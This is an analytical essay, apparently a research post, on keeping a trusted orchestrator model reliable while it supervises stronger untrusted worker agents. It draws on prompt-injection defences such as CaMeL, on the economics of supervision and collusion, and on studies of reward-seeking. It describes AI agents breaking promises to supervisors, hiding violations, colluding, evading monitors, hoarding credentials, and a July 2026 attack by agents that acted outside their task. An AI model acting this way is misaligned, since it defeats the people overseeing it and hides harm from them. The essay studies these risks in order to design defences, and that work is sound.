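A worker can't persuade a planner that never reads its output. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design based on this idea. A privileged model reads the user's instructions and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material, such as incoming email, and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, gives the privileged model labels in place of the quarantined model's output.

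If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores the text as VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, without ever having seen the email's text. Willison still called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

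It also had a gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed in 2025 with CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. The steps are safe, but if someone has tampered with the notes, the document goes to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole job as a short program before seeing any data. The software that runs the program tracks where every value came from and checks it against a policy. For example, it might ask the user before sending the document to an address they don't already trust.

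The company's planner could write a script that gives each of the 400 affected programs to a worker, runs the tests and merges the changes that pass. If a worker argued for access to the customer database, nothing would happen, because the script has no step for granting it. But a worker that needed access because it really had found old encrypted records there couldn't get it either. The design also doesn't judge the workers' code beyond running the tests, so any code that passes still goes into the company's software.

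### What a fixed plan costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 industrial tasks in a system much like the company's, with an orchestrator and four specialized workers. Running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The two strongest models lost an average of 13.4 points, which implies an average loss of about 27 for the other three.

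Most failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the data arrived. In some others, a worker couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different dates, which the program then used. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately didn't protect the whole system, because one agent's untrusted output could become part of another's instructions. They fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, which lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average.

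Other tests also found large losses. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on, and that a newer system with similar tracking completed about twice as many. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems, who had less reason to get the best performance out of CaMeL.

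Fixed plans are hardest to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since the planner must anticipate pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that such plans needed about 40 branches, compared with 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Leading models kept at most 57% of their performance when restricted to fixed plans, although some smaller open models improved. False information could still influence which branch of the plan the agent followed. In the company, a plan with the rule "if the worker reports a shortage of time, grant 200 hours" would leave the decision to the worker.

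These drawbacks are a particular problem for a small trusted planner. Willison points out that the planning model has to be quite sophisticated, while the model that reads the data can be much weaker. The company instead has a weak planner writing the program for strong workers. Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model in both roles, so their results don't show how this arrangement would perform, but the larger losses among their weaker models are discouraging.

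### Giving the small model the last word

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try an arrangement in *Intent Contracts* that better suits the company's capability gap. The strong model reads everything and decides what to do next, but it has no tools. For each step, it must submit a "contract" that describes the goal in at most 100 words and quotes the user's request exactly. Code checks the quotation. A small trusted model then writes a command that carries out only the part of the contract that the user's words support. In their tests, GPT-6.1 Terra was the strong model and GLM-5.3-Flash the small one.

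Wang and colleagues compared this with a small model that reviewed the strong model's commands and could only approve or refuse each one whole. In one experiment, they led the strong model to add harmless work that the user hadn't requested. Neither system did the extra work, but the one with contracts completed the real task in 27 of 30 runs, and the one with a reviewer in 16. If a worker asks for sample records and permanent access together, the company's planner could likewise fetch the records itself and give the worker no access.

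Contracts didn't help when the request was ambiguous. Some users asked for changes to things like "my stale jobs" without listing them, and the strong model often chose the wrong ones. Over 96 tasks, the system with contracts made unauthorized changes in 29, compared with 14 for the strong model working alone. It also completed more tasks safely, 35 compared with 21, because it acted more often. The median task took 210 seconds instead of 25.

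Telling the small model to decline whenever it was unsure made almost no difference. It declined 10 contracts instead of 5, and unauthorized changes occurred in 30 tasks. The contracts named specific jobs and quoted the user accurately, so the model had no reason to doubt them. It could have seen the mistake only by looking at the jobs themselves, which it had no access to. But every object that changed appeared in the contract for that step, so someone who knew the jobs could use the contracts to find the errors afterwards.

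### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in human organizations. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior can have formal authority while a subordinate who knows more has real authority.

In their model, the two must choose a project from several, some of them very bad. The superior learns which projects are good with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$. An informed superior picks the best project and gains $B$. An uninformed one can't risk choosing blindly, so it approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which also yields $B$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise nothing. Before the cost of gathering information, the superior expects to gain

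$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The subordinate in effect makes the decision with probability $(1-E)e$. If the company's planner understands 10% of requests ($E = 0.1$) and the workers know what they want 90% of the time ($e = 0.9$), the workers in effect decide 81% of requests, even though the planner has the formal right to refuse every one. Supervising 100 workers makes this worse because the planner has less time to learn about each request.

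Approval can do more damage in the company than in the model, because a bad request may cause a loss $L$. An uninformed planner should then approve a request only if

$$\alpha B > (1-\alpha)L.$$

If 95% of requests are justified, approving a request is the better choice unless the harm $L$ from approving a bad one is more than 19 times the benefit of approving a good one. Training that rewards only finished jobs in effect sets $L$ to zero.

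The orchestrator could instead refuse whenever it was unsure. Wang and colleagues gave one of their reviewers that instruction, along with the strong model's stated goal, and it refused 154 proposals on the ambiguous tasks. 19 tasks ended safely, compared with 35 under contracts. Refusing more often reduced the number of changes, but 49% of the tasks in which the reviewer allowed any change included an unauthorized one, compared with 45% under contracts.

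Limits enforced in code are the best reply to Aghion and Tirole's problem because they don't depend on what the planner knows. If every database credential expires after an hour and can read at most 50 records, a mistaken approval exposes at most 50 records, however persuasive the worker was. The workers keep real authority within the limits, but $L$ is smaller, so approving an uncertain request becomes more reasonable. The company would also need to limit the total, because 100 workers with such credentials could read 5,000 records an hour.

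Setting the limits still takes knowledge, but engineers can supply it in advance and reuse it for many tasks. Muruaga needed only three to nine forbidden pairs for each kind of work, plus up to eight longer sequences. Deciding who may raise a limit when a job needs more is harder. If the planner can raise it whenever a worker gives a good reason, the limit is only as reliable as the planner's judgement. If only engineers can raise it, they become the uninformed superiors, and Willison warns that people who must approve everything soon click "OK" as fast as they can.

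The company therefore needs limits that honest work seldom reaches, so that engineers have few exceptions to consider. Köpf, Nießen and colleagues argue that tests of code-enforced defences do not measure this benefit when they count only completed tasks. They propose also measuring the share of consequential actions that an agent can safely take without asking a person.

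## Can the orchestrator stay trustworthy while it works?

A trustworthy orchestrator may become less trustworthy as it works, because most of its information comes from the workers it supervises. The company's planner, for example, sees the code mainly through its workers' summaries. Limits enforced in ordinary software hold regardless of the planner's judgement, but every decision within those limits still depends on it.

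The orchestrator's workers could mislead it, so that it makes bad decisions while still trying to serve the company. They could also win it over, so that it knows about a problem but doesn't report it. Even if the workers do nothing, its training could change its goals. A test of the orchestrator's intentions wouldn't reveal that workers had misled it, since its intentions would still be good.

Small errors can build up. Suppose the workers send 1,000 reports a week, 1% of them contain an important false claim, and the orchestrator catches nine in ten of those. One false claim then enters its notes each week, and if nobody removes any, it is relying on 52 after a year. The false claims can also support one another. Once the notes include a false claim that the billing tests need permanent access to the customer database, the next request for such access looks routine. This can happen without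 any worker lying, since a summary can mislead by leaving something out.

### The price of silence

Economists have studied supervisors who find a problem and hide it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a principal who employs a worker to make parts and an engineer to inspect a sample of them. The principal can't see which parts are faulty and has to rely on the engineer's report. If the principal can observe every payment, the easy solution is to pay the engineer a fixed wage, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and to base the worker's pay on the report.

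This stops working if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. In the extreme case, the engineer can always understate the faults and the principal learns nothing else about quality, so the reports are worthless and hiring an engineer wastes money.

In the version Tirole published in 1986, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, so the principal can pay for disclosure. Let $\Delta$ be what the worker would lose if the evidence came out. The worker would pay up to $\Delta$ for silence, so the supervisor's pay must satisfy

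$$w_{\text{disclose}} - w_{\text{silent}} \ge \Delta.$$

Suppose a batch earns the worker $300 normally, but only $100 if the engineer shows that it is faulty. The worker would pay the engineer up to $200 to hide the faults, so the engineer must earn at least $200 more for revealing them. The principal could cut the normal payment to $200, which would halve the bonus needed but also give the worker less reason to make good parts. Tirole concludes that the possibility of such deals considerably restricts the incentives an organization can use.

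*On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) shows that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if a supervisor monitors the worker's effort and reports "hard" information, meaning evidence that is easy to verify. In the example, the batch could earn $300 only when the engineer proves that it is good, and $100 otherwise. A worker with faulty parts would then gain nothing from the engineer's silence.

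A worker can also pay a supervisor in advance not to monitor, which leaves no evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) add this possibility to Tirole's model in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*. They find that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

### A supervisor without a salary

Training can give the planner an incentive to stay silent about violations even if no worker bribes it. The Conductor's reward, for example, is 1 for success and 0.5 for failure. If reporting a violation means stopping the job, the planner gets 0.5 more by staying silent and completing the job successfully.

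Suppose the company adds a reward $d$ for disclosing a violation and a penalty $F$ for hiding one, and its audits catch a hidden violation with probability $q$. Training favours disclosure only if

$$0.5 + d \ge 1 - qF.$$

If disclosure earns no reward and audits catch one hidden violation in ten ($q = 0.1$), the penalty must be at least 5. If the planner gets better at avoiding detection and $q$ falls to 0.02, the penalty must be at least 25.

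Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses this kind of training, in which an agent earns rewards for completing a mission and penalties when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. If breaking the rules earns more reward after penalties, training can teach the agent to treat safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted. Further training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor.

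The comparison with Tirole's engineer is limited because the engineer weighs each offer, whereas the planner may receive no rewards at all once it is in use. The inequality describes which habits training strengthens, and those habits may not carry over to a new situation.

Tirole's fixed wage doesn't carry over well either. The Conductor learned from differences between the rewards for its plans, so if every plan earned the same reward, it would learn nothing. The company could instead train the planner's reporting separately, using jobs in which engineers had planted violations and knew the right answer. The company should reward only reports that the evidence supports, or the planner might learn to accuse innocent workers.

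Rewarding efficiency can discourage an orchestrator from checking its workers, much as an agreement not to look would. NVIDIA trained Orchestrator-8B with higher rewards for runs that cost less and finished sooner. An orchestrator trained this way gets a higher reward if it reads fewer of its workers' files, as long as the job still appears to succeed.

### Siding with the workers

Supervisors sometimes protect the people they supervise without taking a bribe. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their workshops because they usually sided with the employees. In many cases, common sense and even the general interest led a controller to falsify information to make the group's results look good enough.

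AI agents can also put their peers ahead of their assignments. Some of the agents in the July 2026 attack did so, though they weren't supervisors. The reviewers in Luo and colleagues' game had a role closer to the planner's, and they accepted work without reading it, but the game rewarded them for doing so. The smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' debates often didn't check a stronger model's objections. But the AI reviewer in one of Vaid's experiments rejected almost every cheat, so models that judge others don't always defer to them.

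The company should therefore test its planner for favouritism. If the same developer made the planner and the workers, the planner might favour code that resembles its own. Engineers could give it code changes with known faults, some written by its own model and some by others, and compare how many faults it misses in each group. They could also check whether it is less likely to stop another model, for instance by comparing how often it stops a worker that has clearly broken a rule with how often it stops an ordinary program that did the same damage.

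### Hidden orchestrators

Workers may not know that an orchestrator exists. Fukui (2026) argues in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* that hiding the orchestrator distorts the whole team's behaviour, especially the orchestrator's.

The study used 365 runs with teams of five agents, all instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different personalities. Some teams had a visible leader, some had no leader, and others had a hidden orchestrator whose edited summaries reached the members as automatic policy updates. Half of the conditions added detailed ethical instructions.

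In one task, the agents lived together under an automated system that made increasingly abusive demands, ending with an order to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. They could speak publicly, whisper to one another or write a private monologue. Fukui scored each team with a "dissociation index",

$$DI = z(\text{monologue}) + z(\text{protective words}) - z(\text{sexual words}),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above the average for all teams. With the ethical instructions, teams with a hidden orchestrator scored almost one standard deviation higher than teams with a visible leader. Their members also spent more of their actions on private monologue:

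| Team | Leader or orchestrator | Other members |
|---|---|---|
| Visible leader | 21.5% | 5.4% |
| Hidden orchestrator | 43.7% | 11.2% |
| No leader | None | 6.1% |

The orchestrator's instructions may explain its monologue more simply. They said that the members didn't know it existed and that its statements were "not directly visible" to them, so it had little reason to speak publicly. The two kinds of led team used similar amounts of protective and sexual language, so most of the difference in the index comes from the monologue. Fukui also found the gap between the orchestrator and its workers after the fact and had not preregistered it as a prediction.

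The other members had no such instruction and still wrote about twice as much private monologue as members of the other teams, which is harder to explain. Perhaps policy updates from an unknown source made them more guarded. The "dissociation" index only counts types of action and keywords, and nobody has checked that it measures anything like the psychological disorder its name suggests.

In the other task, the teams reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every team found at least one, so Fukui concluded that tests of output would miss the internal distortion. But the scoring program also recorded hits in all 60 runs with a specification that had no planted errors, which makes the perfect score much less informative. The two tasks were also so different that good performance on the review is little evidence of how the agents behaved under abuse.

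The study gives the company a mild reason to tell workers that the planner exists, and doing so has almost no downside. But the study doesn't show that hiding a planner makes it less loyal to the company.

A small pilot with another model may matter more to a company that wants a weak planner. Teams of Llama 3.3 70B never found the contradiction planted in the specification, and their overall success fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds of piloting. Fukui suspects that the social interaction distracted the model from the document. The pilot had only 26 runs, so the cause is uncertain, but the company should test how well its planner reads documents during a busy job, as well as when reading is its only task.

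### Training a model to please its grader

Training a planner for results could change its goals. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the model's work. A model can earn high scores by trying to do what its developers want, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two approaches look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

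Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one thing and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model does $f$ when the grader favours it and the developer opposes it, the measure is

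$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues first applied it to three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the developer and one to please users. The method identified the right party in most cases, though it was less reliable for the model trained to please users.

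They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its programming task without it. The versions broke the promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want finishing | Difference |
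|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also measured harmless choices of programming style across 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leaders and European law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was strong in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

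The late version's 9% offers little reassurance, because that version kept its promise when it thought honesty would be rewarded. A planner like this would be honest only while it expected someone to grade its honesty. Both reasons for trusting the planner, its test record and its limited capability, would then be weaker. The record would mostly show that it knew what the testers wanted, and the training that taught it to direct workers would also have made it more capable.

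The company's planner may not develop the same tendency. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this type of training. The Conductor's training was also short, but nobody has reported running this test on it. Højmark and colleagues expect models to discover reward-seeking more easily as they become more aware of their situation, which favours a small planner.

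### Why such habits spread

A habit that earns reward in many kinds of task has an advantage over one that works in only one kind. Suppose a model completes 10,000 successful training runs, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. Training can strengthen a trick specific to one kind at most 100 times, but it can strengthen the habit of working out what the grader rewards in all 10,000 runs. If every run involved the same kind of task, training could strengthen the specific trick 10,000 times too.

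Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a separate toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training even if it is very rare at the start.

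The company wants a planner that can direct many kinds of work, which requires varied training. A planner trained only to manage software updates would be under less of this pressure, but it would be less useful when the company needed to choose a cloud provider.

Training can also improve a model's conduct. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios improved results on several alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including on types of situation the training hadn't covered. The effects were much weaker on other models, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough for them or newer models had less room to improve.

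Better results on alignment tests aren't conclusive, because a model that seeks reward may also do well on them. Baum adds that an agent that can tell alignment training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow safety rules only during alignment training. The company could check for this by repeating Højmark and colleagues' measurement after the extra training. If the planner still sided with the grader, the better results would be less reassuring.

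### Replacing and auditing the planner

Replacing the planner with a fresh instance every month would limit how many false beliefs it accumulates. If each new instance started with notes that engineers had verified, the planner in the earlier example would never hold more than about five false claims. Frequent replacement could also discourage secret deals, which Tirole argues are easier to sustain in long relationships. He uses this to explain why organizations hire outside consultants and move civil servants between posts.

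The evidence from AI agents is more mixed. In Cahyono's experiments, wiping both agents' memories ended collusion once the rewards for it had stopped, but new agents usually learned to collude while the rewards continued. A fresh instance also has the same training as the one it replaces, so replacing a planner that learned to please its grader during training doesn't fix the problem.

Structured reports would leave workers less room to persuade the planner. Each worker could fill in a form listing the programs it changed, the tests it ran and the credentials it used, instead of writing a free-form summary. Software could check most of these entries before the planner saw them, which would bring the reports closer to the hard information in Kessler's model. The evidence for this is indirect. It comes mainly from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who used separate channels for instructions and data,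 with a small drop in performance. A form can also leave out things its designer didn't expect, so workers would still need a way to report them.

For some facts, such as active credentials and computing time, the planner could rely on direct measurements instead of workers' reports. Measurements are safer than reports only if workers can't alter them and they measure the right thing. The first server check in the Fugu-Ultra run didn't meet the second condition.

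The company can also measure the planner directly. Højmark and colleagues' method requires access to the model's parameters and about 20 million tokens of invented documents for each copy, which is practical for a small planner that the company runs itself. The company could apply the test before and after each round of training, using copies that it then deletes. A negative result would be only moderately reassuring, because the models in the study sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task.

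An outside audit could catch problems that the planner misses or hides. If 2% of the planner's approvals are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 of them at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake. If only 1 in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is about 1%, so the auditor should concentrate on the approved requests that could do the most damage. The auditor also has to inspect the systems themselves, since the planner's notes may repeat the false claims that led to the mistake.

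Auditors are supervisors too, and Tirole lists them among people who might hide what they find. An auditor from outside the company, or a trusted model from a different developer, would at least have fewer ties to the workers. The company should also keep some audit results out of the planner's training. If every finding affects the planner's reward, training will favour whatever the auditors fail to notice, and Baum argues that improving the monitor only continues the contest between the two. The company can still use the withheld results to decide whether to keep the planner.

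## Is an aligned orchestrator enough to keep the whole from seeking power?

An aligned orchestrator is probably not enough to keep the whole system from seeking power, because a system can gain power without anyone planning it. The argument that it is enough has three premises:

1. A system seeks power only if some part of it plans to.
2. Every such plan has to pass through the orchestrator.
3. An aligned orchestrator rejects such plans.

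If all three hold, the system won't seek power. Power here means control over resources and decisions that the principal would find hard to take back. A worker that keeps one password has gained a resource. If the company's workers together held passwords to every system it owns, they would have power, whether or not any of them had sought it.

The word "aligned" also needs a fixed meaning. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against treating harmful outcomes as proof of misalignment, because almost any harm can then count as "unintended" after the fact. If the company called its planner aligned only when everything turned out well, an aligned planner would be enough by definition. Here, an aligned orchestrator is one that tries to do what its principal wants, given what it knows at the time. Nobody can currently show that a trusted model meets this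 definition, but we can test the argument by assuming that it does.

### Growth without a plan

Resource-seeking can spread by selection. Suppose the company now runs 100 teams of workers, each with its own instructions and working notes. After every round of jobs, the planner fills the next round with copies of the teams that succeeded. In ten teams, the notes include advice to keep old credentials and reserve more computing time than a job needs. These teams spend less time waiting for access, so they succeed 1.2 times as often as the others.

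If a share $p_0$ of the teams hoards at the start and hoarders succeed $w$ times as often, their share after $t$ rounds is, apart from luck,

$$p_t = \frac{p_0 w^t}{p_0 w^t + 1 - p_0}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $w = 1.2$, hoarders make up 41% of the teams after 10 rounds and 81% after 20. Their share grows because the planner keeps the teams that do their jobs, as the company wanted, not because any team becomes greedier.

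If an ordinary team uses 10 units of computing time per round and a hoarding team uses 15, average use rises by a third over the 20 rounds, but never by more than 2% in a single round. Comparing each team with its own past would reveal nothing, because a team and its copies use the same amount every time. The planner has to compare the teams it renews with the teams it drops. Let $z_i$ be what team $i$ uses and $w_i$ the number of copies it gets. As long as copies behave like the originals, average use changes from one round to the next by

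$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar w}.$$

This is a simple case of the Price equation from biology. A positive covariance means that the renewal rule itself is raising use. But a few rounds of results would not show this clearly. If ordinary teams succeed half the time, the hoarders' success rate is only 1.6 standard errors above theirs after five rounds and 2.6 after ten. The planner would notice sooner by counting teams with leftover credentials, since that number would rise from 10 to about 22 in five rounds.

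Once it has noticed, it can change the rule:

| What the planner does | Hoarders after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renews teams by results | 22% | 41% | 81% |
| Drops the half of the hoarders it can detect, then renews by results | 12% | 26% | 68% |
| Removes the advantage of hoarding | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cuts every hoarder's chance of renewal by a quarter | 6% | 4% | 1% |

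The penalty works best, but only if the planner can identify every hoarder. When it can detect only half of them, the other half still multiplies, leaving hoarding that the planner can't see. Removing the advantage of hoarding is more dependable because the planner doesn't need to know which teams are hoarders. If every credential expires between rounds and every team starts with the same computing budget, the hoarders' notes no longer help them succeed.

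Researchers take this kind of selection seriously, though the evidence on AI agents is thin. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven risk factors for groups of agents, including selection pressures, which developers and users exert when they discard and replace agents based on how well they perform in use. It also describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which models played a repeated game that tested cooperation, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%. These are old models, and none could hoard anything like a password. Still, the experiment suggests that the result of selection depends on the models the planner starts with, so a company with well-behaved workers might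 never have ten hoarding teams.

Resources can also pile up when no team hoards them. Großmann cites research on software that directs police patrols. Officers record more crime wherever the software sends them, and it then sends more officers to the same place. This loop can keep escalating even if the records are accurate for every area officers visit. A planner that gave extra computing time to its most successful teams could start the same kind of loop, since extra computing time helps a team succeed.

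### Plans that never reach the orchestrator

Someone who thinks power-seeking takes a plan could treat the whole group as the planner. There is a serious philosophical case for this. *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026) introduces List's concept of group agency, on which a corporation or a nation-state is best understood as an agent with goals. Hammond and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to say that one termite has the goal of building a mound, but we can predict what the colony will do by assigning it that goal. They suggest that seeking power could similarly be useful to a group of AI agents even when it isn't useful to any member. They call this speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

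But if a "plan" can be just a pattern across 100 teams, some plans never reach the orchestrator as something to accept or reject. In the selection example, the planner received job results and requests for computing time, so refusing plans would have made no difference. If "plan" is defined more narrowly, power can grow without one.

Plans in the ordinary sense can also bypass the orchestrator. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took work from a coordinator nobody had appointed. Morris (2026) recounts in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that they also made identity badges when impostors began posting messages.

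One way to keep plans visible is to write them as separate documents that somebody else has to approve. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) proposes organizing AI systems this way, so that no single model plans, chooses and acts. Several models propose plans, and independent critics help select one. Other agents carry it out in small steps with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors check the results and guide revisions. For the encryption library, three models might each write a plan. Critics from other developers would compare how much access each plan needs, and engineers would choose one. The workers would then update ten programs and wait for approval before updating the next ten.

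Drexler contrasts this with a single agent whose goals are open-ended and whose plans may be secret. Extra access is less useful for a task with a fixed end than for an open-ended goal. Drexler's design also allows for imperfect models that "usually do approximately what humans intend", arranged so that their failures do less damage. The separation is between roles, so a very capable model could fill any of them.

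One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objects that a developer could also give a single agent a deadline and a budget. Another calculates that picking one plan out of $N$ conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, so choosing from four billion plans conveys about 32 bits, while a single plan may contain many thousands. If the company's planner picks one of eight plans, it contributes at most three bits and the models that wrote the plans contribute the rest. This is a bigger problem for quality than for safety, because vetoing a dangerous plan takes only one bit, though the planner still has to recognize the danger.

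A reader of Drexler's post raised a further objection that is closer to the selection example. The reader argued that even if every agent is mostly aligned, there is "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget". Someone replied that every deception leaves a record and that people stop using models they catch deceiving them. The first reader answered that the worry was about the system, not about lying agents. The hoarding teams in the selection example could spread without any false statements in the record. Separating roles would help only if one of the monitors were assigned to compare renewed teams with dropped ones.

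### Plans an aligned orchestrator would approve

An aligned orchestrator is willing to reject a plan for gaining power, but it may not recognize one. It can approve a harmful request because it doesn't understand databases, or because its notes contain a worker's false claim.

A nearly perfect planner might not be enough either. Großmann argues that even very rare failures add up when people use a system at scale. If the planner makes 1,000 access decisions a day and gets one in 100,000 badly wrong, it will make three or four serious mistakes a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much access one mistake can give away, which credential limits and expiry dates mostly determine.

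An aligned planner may also approve a plan for gaining power because the company wants it. Suppose the company tells the planner to win as many maintenance contracts as it can. Acquiring more servers, workers and client passwords is then part of the job, and each approval may be reasonable. Several years later, the clients might be unable to run their own systems without the company's workers, and the company might not understand those systems well enough to replace the workers. The planner could warn the company about this, but an orchestrator that does what its principal wants can't be relied on to stop growth its principal asked for.

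### Pressure from competitors

The company's instructions partly depend on what its competitors do. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) argues that some processes tend to reach the same outcome no matter who carries out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member.

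Critch's main example is the "Production Web", a story told in several versions. Companies automate their managers before their engineers in one version, and after them in another. In one, the automated companies stop using banks because banks are too slow, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. Countries that regulate strictly either relax their rules or fall behind. In every version, people can't stop the resulting network of companies, and humanity eventually goes extinct. All the versions share a competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop because it keeps favouring faster producers whichever company, bank or government gives way first.

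Selection also acts on companies, one level above the orchestrator. Suppose that companies whose orchestrators skip safety checks start with 10% of the market, and that their quarterly growth factor is 1.1 times that of the careful companies. By the same formula as before, they would have 43% of the market after five years, even if every careful company's orchestrator stayed aligned. An orchestrator can change how its own company renews teams, but not how customers choose between companies.

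There are good objections to the story as a forecast. The companies' software has learned objectives that Critch describes as "large and opaque", so the story doesn't show what would happen if every system were aligned. One reader objected that Critch assumes firms will adopt whatever is most efficient, when large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may resist. Careful companies might grow faster if buyers cared enough about safety. Critch still describes aligning the agents and reducing the pressure as complementary and "arguably necessary".

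Hammond and colleagues note that aligning each agent with its own principal doesn't prevent conflict if the principals want different things. If two companies both need scarce processors, each company's loyal planner might reserve more than it needs in case the other does so first.

### The case for designing institutions

In 2026 several writers concluded that safety work should pay more attention to the rules agents operate under. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, begin with a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with the only catch. The authors ask how many will turn back next time. They want people to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives that govern how agents interact as in aligning the agents themselves. The boats show what happens when well-behaved agents compete with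 badly behaved ones, not what happens in a group made up entirely of aligned agents. The example is still close to the company's problem, because the company's workers are untrusted and only its planner is assumed to be aligned.

In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that asking whether a single model behaves well is too narrow a question. Baronchelli thinks the likely outcome is that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. This could still happen if every company had an aligned orchestrator, since each one would have authority only over its own workers. Baronchelli would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in markets. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute proposes changing the agents too, so that AI systems can detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour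 caused them and adjust, instead of depending only on values learned in training.

For systems that share computing power or memory, Großmann points to a proposal by Truong and colleagues to test whether rules, monitoring, sanctions and repair can prevent overuse and help the system recover afterwards. The company could run such a test on its own teams, using processors as the shared resource.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's surroundings can greatly affect its behaviour. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that when OpenAI re-examined the behaviour behind the July attack with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. As Krishnan says, this doesn't show whether the agents still wanted to break in. It also doesn't favour institutions over orchestrators, because an orchestrator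 could provide instructions and software too.

Großmann makes the most general claim, that alignment "does not compose": aligned agents can form a harmful group, an aligned group can do harm once it deals with other institutions, and developers have to establish alignment again at each level. The evidence includes Shen and colleagues' finding that teams of AI agents could behave less ethically than single agents built on the same model. Nakamura and colleagues also found that agents with a shared cooperative goal could end up pursuing conflicting ones after talking privately. Großmann concedes that none of the studies began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. The studies also provide little evidence about an aligned agent with authority over the others. A group of well-meaning equals may drift because none of them is responsible for the whole, whereas the company's planner has that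 responsibility.

### Whose choice is the renewal rule?

Defenders of the orchestrator can use that authority to argue that the selection example shows what a careless orchestrator would do. The planner chose to renew teams by results, and it also sets their budgets. If it is aligned and learns that its rule favours hoarding, it will change the rule. Expiring credentials and equal budgets would be enough to stop hoarding from spreading, and the planner can impose both without understanding the workers' code.

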